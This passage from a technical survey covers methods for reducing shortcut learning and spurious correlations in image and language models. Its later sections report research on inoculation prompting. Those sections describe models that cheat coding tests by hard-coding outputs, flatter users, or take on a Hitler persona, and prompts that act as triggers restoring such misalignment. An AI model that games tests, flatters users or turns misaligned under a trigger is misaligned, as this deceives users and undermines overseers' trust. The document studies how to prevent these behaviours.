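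| | Accuracy of A in the two environments | Accuracy of B in the two environments |
|---|---|---|
| If A is the core feature | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
| If B is the core feature | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |

Both processes produce the same proportions of every combination of A, B and label once the environments are merged. With environment labels, a learner could tell the processes apart, because only the core feature is equally accurate in both environments. Lin and colleagues prove that for any merged dataset of this kind, some other process with different core features would produce the same distribution.

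They tested this on coloured handwritten digits. The core feature was the digit's shape in one version and its colour in the other. In the test data, the spurious feature matched the label only 10 per cent of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape is core | Test accuracy, colour is core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
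| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the core feature alone | Not needed | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Invariant risk minimisation trains a model to use features for which the same classifier is best in every environment. EIIL first uses an ordinary model to estimate the environments, assuming that this model relies on a spurious feature. This assumption was false when colour was the core feature, and EIIL learned to use shape instead. EIIL did well on the other dataset because the assumption happened to hold there.

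### Group labels

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, requires a label for the spurious feature as well as the right answer. Together these define the groups, such as the four in Waterbirds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO looks for the weights w that minimise

max over groups g of L_g(w), where L_g(w) = (1/n_g) × the sum of the losses on the n_g training examples in group g.

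Group DRO removes the reason for keeping a spurious feature. In ordinary training, the best spurious margin s stays above zero however large the core margin c becomes. The group DRO objective depends only on the worst group, whose margin is c minus the size of s, so the best s is zero however rare the minority examples are.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) compared group DRO and other methods using BERT, a small language model. In MultiNLI, two sentences that share many words are usually labelled "entailment", meaning that one follows from the other. On a test set designed to make such shortcuts fail, group DRO raised accuracy from 62.4 to 72.5 per cent. On CivilComments, it raised minority accuracy from 63.5 to 69.5 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 85.2 to 82.1 per cent.

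The method's weakness is that a large network can memorise the minority examples, as the reweighted networks of Sagawa and colleagues did. The training loss is then near zero even for the worst group, whether or not the network uses the shortcut.

Producing the labels can also take a lot of work. Waterbirds has only 4,795 images, but CivilComments has more than 400,000 comments, and *Let Samples Speak* (2025) lists eight demographic identities among that dataset's spurious attributes.

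Balanced subsampling, which worked well for Sagawa and colleagues, uses the same group labels to cut every group to the same size. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) compares ways of choosing training subsets. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 44.7 per cent with a random subset and 89.0 per cent with a balanced one, while average accuracy fell from 95.3 to 92.2 per cent. Choosing examples by difficulty, without group labels, gave a worst-group accuracy of at most 51.1 per cent. On coloured digits, however, choosing the most difficult examples by one measure gave 88.6 per cent, against zero for a random subset. Difficulty can replace group labels when the spurious feature is so easy to learn that nearly all the difficult examples are ones where it predicts the wrong label.

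Balancing can do little when some combinations of attribute and answer never occur in the training data. *Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) tests it on regression, where the model predicts a number and there are far more possible combinations than in classification. On one dataset, the overall error was 0.504 with ordinary training, 0.506 with resampling and 0.522 with reweighting. Resampling helped slightly for combinations with few training examples and made almost no difference for those with none, but it raised the error from 0.256 to 0.385 for those with many.

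### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, needs group labels only for a small balanced dataset. Researchers first train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze everything except the last layer and refit it on the balanced data, usually with a penalty on large weights. In Korakakis and colleagues' comparison, the method did about as well as group DRO, with 72.3 per cent on the shifted MultiNLI test and 69.8 per cent for minority examples in CivilComments.

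Retraining the last layer works because training often builds separate subnetworks for the core and spurious features, and the last layer determines how much each contributes. Qiu and colleagues measured these contributions in a network that had learned two parities. Before retraining, the average last-layer weight on core units was 1.6 times that on spurious units. Retraining on balanced data raised this ratio to 57, and even retraining on the original, unbalanced data raised it to 3.6.

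If the frozen layers do not contain the core feature in usable form, no choice of last-layer weights can recover it. Qiu and colleagues' harder datasets are good evidence for this. One used a degree-14 staircase as the core feature and a degree-10 staircase as the spurious feature, with 60,000 training examples. The other joined pictures of cats or dogs (the core feature) to pictures of trucks or cars (the spurious feature). The table converts their correlations into accuracy on balanced data.

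| Training | Staircases | Joined pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78% | 69% |
| Ordinary, then last layer retrained on balanced data | 81% | 78% |
| Whole network trained on balanced data | 88% | 85% |

Retraining the last layer recovered about a third of the lost accuracy on the staircases and about half on the pictures. Recovering the rest required changing the layers below.

Much of the method's success on Waterbirds may come from pretraining. Pretrained networks often already represent the core feature well when training on the task begins, whereas networks with random initial weights never learn to recognize the birds. The length of ordinary training also matters, and in *Corner Cases* (2025) last-layer retraining worked best after 20 epochs (passes through the training data).

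### Using an early model's mistakes

Just Train Twice assumes that a network learns the spurious feature well before the core feature, and uses this assumption in place of group labels. Researchers train a first model for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong. They give those examples more weight, or repeat them, and train a second model.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 examples, the minority, contradict x₃. If the first model copies x₃, its mistakes are exactly those 100 examples, and counting each of them nine times balances the data. But if the first model has learned parts of both features and gets 60 minority and 60 majority examples wrong, half of the extra weight goes to majority examples, and 40 minority examples get none.

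Qiu and colleagues scored the inferred groups by dividing the number of examples in both the inferred and the true minority by the number in at least one of them. This score is 1 for a perfect match and 0.375 in the example just given. The early model identified the minority well when the features were parities, which a network learns one after the other. On the harder staircases and joined pictures, where the network learns both features together, the score stayed below 0.5 no matter when the researchers stopped training the early model.

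A second model trained on the best of these guesses had a worst-group accuracy of 42 per cent on the staircases and 53 per cent on the pictures, where random answers would give 50 per cent. The score was also poor on all the real datasets tested. The method therefore works best on benchmarks whose spurious feature is much simpler than the core feature, which is true of most popular artificial benchmarks.

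### Mixing minority features into majority examples

Interpolated learning, which Korakakis and colleagues introduced, also finds minority examples through a weak model's mistakes, but it uses them differently. The weak model is TinyBERT, which is too small to memorise many exceptions. For each majority example, the method picks a random minority example with the same label. It then replaces the majority example's internal representation, z_maj, with

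(1 − r) z_maj + r z_min,

where r is a random number between 0 and 0.5. The label stays the same, and the whole network learns from the mixture.

Suppose the representation has a core part, which is +1 for every example of a class, and a spurious part, which is +1 for majority examples and −1 for minority examples. Mixing leaves the core part at 1 but changes the spurious part of majority examples to 1 − 2r, which averages ½. With a minority share of 0.1, the average agreement between the spurious part and the label falls from 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 to 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the spurious feature is still useful, but much less than before.

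Korakakis and colleagues report the following average accuracies. The first two columns of figures cover three tasks in which a model compares two texts, and the last column covers minority examples in two text-classification datasets.

| Method | Source of group information | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Minority examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 87.8% | 50.7% | 49.6% |
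| Group DRO | Group labels | 87.1% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | Balanced set | 87.0% | 62.8% | 63.4% |
| Just Train Twice | First model's mistakes, with group labels for tuning | 86.8% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| Interpolated learning | Weak model's mistakes | 87.4% | 67.1% | 67.6% |

Interpolated learning did best on the shifted tests and on minority examples, even against methods that had more information. It also helped larger models. For T5, a language model with three billion weights, it raised the average over five shifted tests from 70.8 to 77.3 per cent. But average accuracy on the two classification datasets fell from 83.2 to 81.8 per cent.

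The method also assumes that the mistakes of the weak model, TinyBERT, are mostly minority examples. If they are mostly ambiguous texts, mixing them in does not supply the missing minority features. There are also no minority examples to mix in when the spurious feature always agrees with the label.

### Several models that disagree

When the spurious feature predicts the label in every training example, Qiu and colleagues mention a different approach, which tries to learn diverse features instead of a single solution. Researchers train several models, or several output layers on one network, that all fit the labelled data. An extra loss term penalises them for giving the same answers on unlabelled inputs. Someone then labels a few of the inputs on which the models disagree, and the researchers keep the model that gets the most of these right.

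In the three-bit example, the unlabelled inputs could be the last four rows of the table. If one model copies x₃, a second model that fits the training rows but disagrees with the first on every other row must compute x₁x₂. One correct label is then enough to tell which model is right. If each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, going by the majority of five labels still identifies the right model about 99 per cent of the time.

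The unlabelled inputs must contain new combinations of the features, because both models give the same answers on the first four rows.

Disagreement alone is also not enough to find the intended function. The 16 functions that fit the training rows form eight pairs that disagree on every unseen row, and only one pair contains x₁x₂. The procedure succeeds here because a network is likely to learn "copy x₃" first. With longer inputs, a second model could copy x₃ on inputs that resemble the training data and reverse it on all others. Requiring the two models' answers to be statistically unrelated, rather than opposite, removes the reward for this reversal. But a few labels still help only if the intended function is among the candidates.

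### Tuning and ordinary baselines

Published gains depend on how researchers choose the learning rate, the length of training and other settings. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) notes that all the methods in its comparison use group labels to select the final model, even those trained without such labels. A method that needs no group labels for training may still need them for tuning.

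Tuning is unreliable if the validation data contain few minority examples. With ten such examples and a true accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a poor setting can easily score higher than a good one. With 100 examples, it is 4 points. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) deliberately used small datasets with very strong spurious correlations in both the training and validation data. They found that the shortage of minority examples made it hard to choose settings for any method, and that automatic tools for finding the groups performed poorly.

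In tests, methods based on explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining. Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent. It adds copies of training images to the data, each with a small edit that would reverse the model's answer. These copies need correct labels, which provide the information that the original data lacked.

Delzer and Bender also note that ordinary training sometimes matched or outperformed the specialised methods in earlier independent benchmarks. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020) describes one of these, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, in which no method for learning invariant features consistently beat ordinary training across a range of image tasks when model selection was careful and fair. Qiu and colleagues cite work in which balancing the classes, without group labels, did about as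 well as group DRO on real datasets.

The amount of data and the choice of test explain some of these differences. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), invariant risk minimisation beat ordinary training on coloured digits by 3 percentage points with 500 training examples and by 1 point with 2,000. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that its two best methods gained about 10 per cent on digits when the test data reversed the spurious correlation, and 1 to 3 percentage points in a milder test.

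Rankings that combine results from different papers deserve particular caution. For example, *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) takes competing methods' results from their original papers where possible, so differences in tuning may explain part of its ranking.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

For a language model, the extra information can be a description in words. Inoculation prompting trains the model on examples that include an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves out that instruction when people use the model. Two groups arrived at the idea at about the same time.

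Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short mathematics questions with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the fine-tuned model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. An instruction about capitals had the reverse effect. With three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced misaligned answers afterwards. The researchers compared different prompts on the insecure code dataset, where a meaningless prompt did not help.

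Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data with a spurious correlation. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this relation. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the shortcut, but stating the correlation in the training prompt recovered most of the lost accuracy. Naming the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

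Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction already makes the model more likely to produce the unwanted behaviour, so training changes the model less. This resembles gradient starvation, with the instruction as the dominant feature.

Wichers and colleagues express the idea as a rough formula. The change in a trait, measured without the instruction, is

k × (T_data − T_prompt).

T_data is the level of the trait in the training answers, and T_prompt is the original model's level when given the instruction. The factor k measures how well the change carries over once the instruction is removed, and it was close to 1 in the tests. Suppose a model scores 10 out of 100 for flattery, the training answers score 90, and an instruction to flatter raises the original model's score to 80. With k = 1, ordinary fine-tuning raises the model's score to 90, but inoculated fine-tuning raises it only to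 20.

The formula also predicts that inoculation can block a wanted trait if the instruction elicits that trait too. An instruction to be playful also makes a model more empathetic, and inoculating against playfulness stopped the model from learning empathy. Small changes in wording can matter as well. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' wrong answers much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct" did. Designers also have to know beforehand which behaviour they want to prevent.

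### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

Inoculation creates a new ambiguity. If every training example has the same instruction, the model can connect the unwanted behaviour with the instruction's meaning, its wording or its general form. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, with and without the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Models trained without the instruction called themselves Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to a question about their name. Seven of the ten models trained with it did so at most 1 per cent of the time. But when the question came with the original instruction, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent, and it was also substantial when a model was told *never* to adopt unexpected characters.

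Results varied greatly between runs, and a different inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers. Training a model on its own answers also helped. In an experiment that trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the model gave misaligned answers 21.6 per cent of the time when given the exact inoculation prompt if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

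Dubiński and colleagues also qualify an earlier finding about insecure code presented as teaching material. GPT-4.1 trained on this code seemed well behaved in ordinary tests, but gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions had a similar educational framing.

A natural remedy is to leave the inoculation prompt off some examples. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) use a small set of clean examples, which show the desired behaviour without the unwanted one. They pair these with varied prompts, including some that forbid the unwanted behaviour, and keep the inoculation prompt on the rest. Clean examples made up 5 per cent of the data, repeated until they filled a quarter of the training positions. Across six combinations of model and behaviour, models trained this way showed less unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts than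 models trained with plain inoculation, and on average kept more of the desired behaviour. Mislabelling bad examples as clean weakened the protection, but mislabelling clean examples as bad did little harm.

A user can still trigger the behaviour by typing the inoculation prompt. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, therefore replace the prompt with a new token, an artificial word that they train to stand for the behaviour and then delete before deployment. They compared this with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method on current open models. When Qwen3.6-27B had been trained on reckless sports advice and was then prompted with the English description of the behaviour, it gave misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time under the older method and 0.1 per cent under the new one.

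They also trained the same model on programming solutions that cheat by hard-coding the expected output.

| Training | Cheats without a request | Cheats when the user types the description | Correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% | Not reported |
| English description plus clean examples | 4.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% |
| Deleted token plus clean examples | 4.4% | 29.7% | 65.1% |

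The original model cheated 31.5 per cent of the time when asked, so with the token deleted, the trained model was almost no more willing to cheat than the original. But the method failed on flattery and harassment. The researchers conclude that it hides the behaviour rather than removing it, and an attacker with access to the weights could partly recover the reckless advice in two of three models. These limits matter in practice because Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

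### Removing a concept from the activations

In concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, researchers first find directions in the model's internal activations that represent the unwanted concept. They then remove those directions at every step of fine-tuning. For a single direction v of length 1, this means replacing the activations h with h − (h·v)v. The gradient passes through the same operation, so training cannot reduce the loss by using v.

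In a network with one hidden unit for x₃ and another for x₁x₂, blocking the x₃ unit would leave x₁x₂ as the only way to fit the data. The method therefore requires someone to identify the concept and the network to have another way to do the task. If other units also encode x₃, training can rebuild the shortcut there. If the wanted and unwanted behaviours share a direction, blocking it prevents both, as happened when Nadaf blocked the directions associated with recklessness.

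*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared concept ablation with inoculation prompting in nine settings, each with one desired and one unwanted trait. On average, concept ablation had a worse tradeoff between keeping the desired trait and suppressing the unwanted one. However, results varied widely between settings, and the confidence intervals were too wide to rank the two methods firmly.

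The ranking of the methods changed slightly in three settings where no prompt could reliably produce the unwanted trait. In one, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher that the model did not know, and the researchers wanted the model to learn French without the cipher. Asking the model to use the cipher had no effect before training, so the inoculation prompt did not stop it from starting to learn the cipher. Across the three settings, inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, and concept ablation was slightly better.

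The researchers' own method, the inoculation adapter, did well in all three. The adapter is a small set of extra weights. They train it on the unwanted trait alone, attach it to the model during fine-tuning and then discard it. With the adapter supplying the cipher, the rest of the model learned to speak French without reliably learning to encode it.
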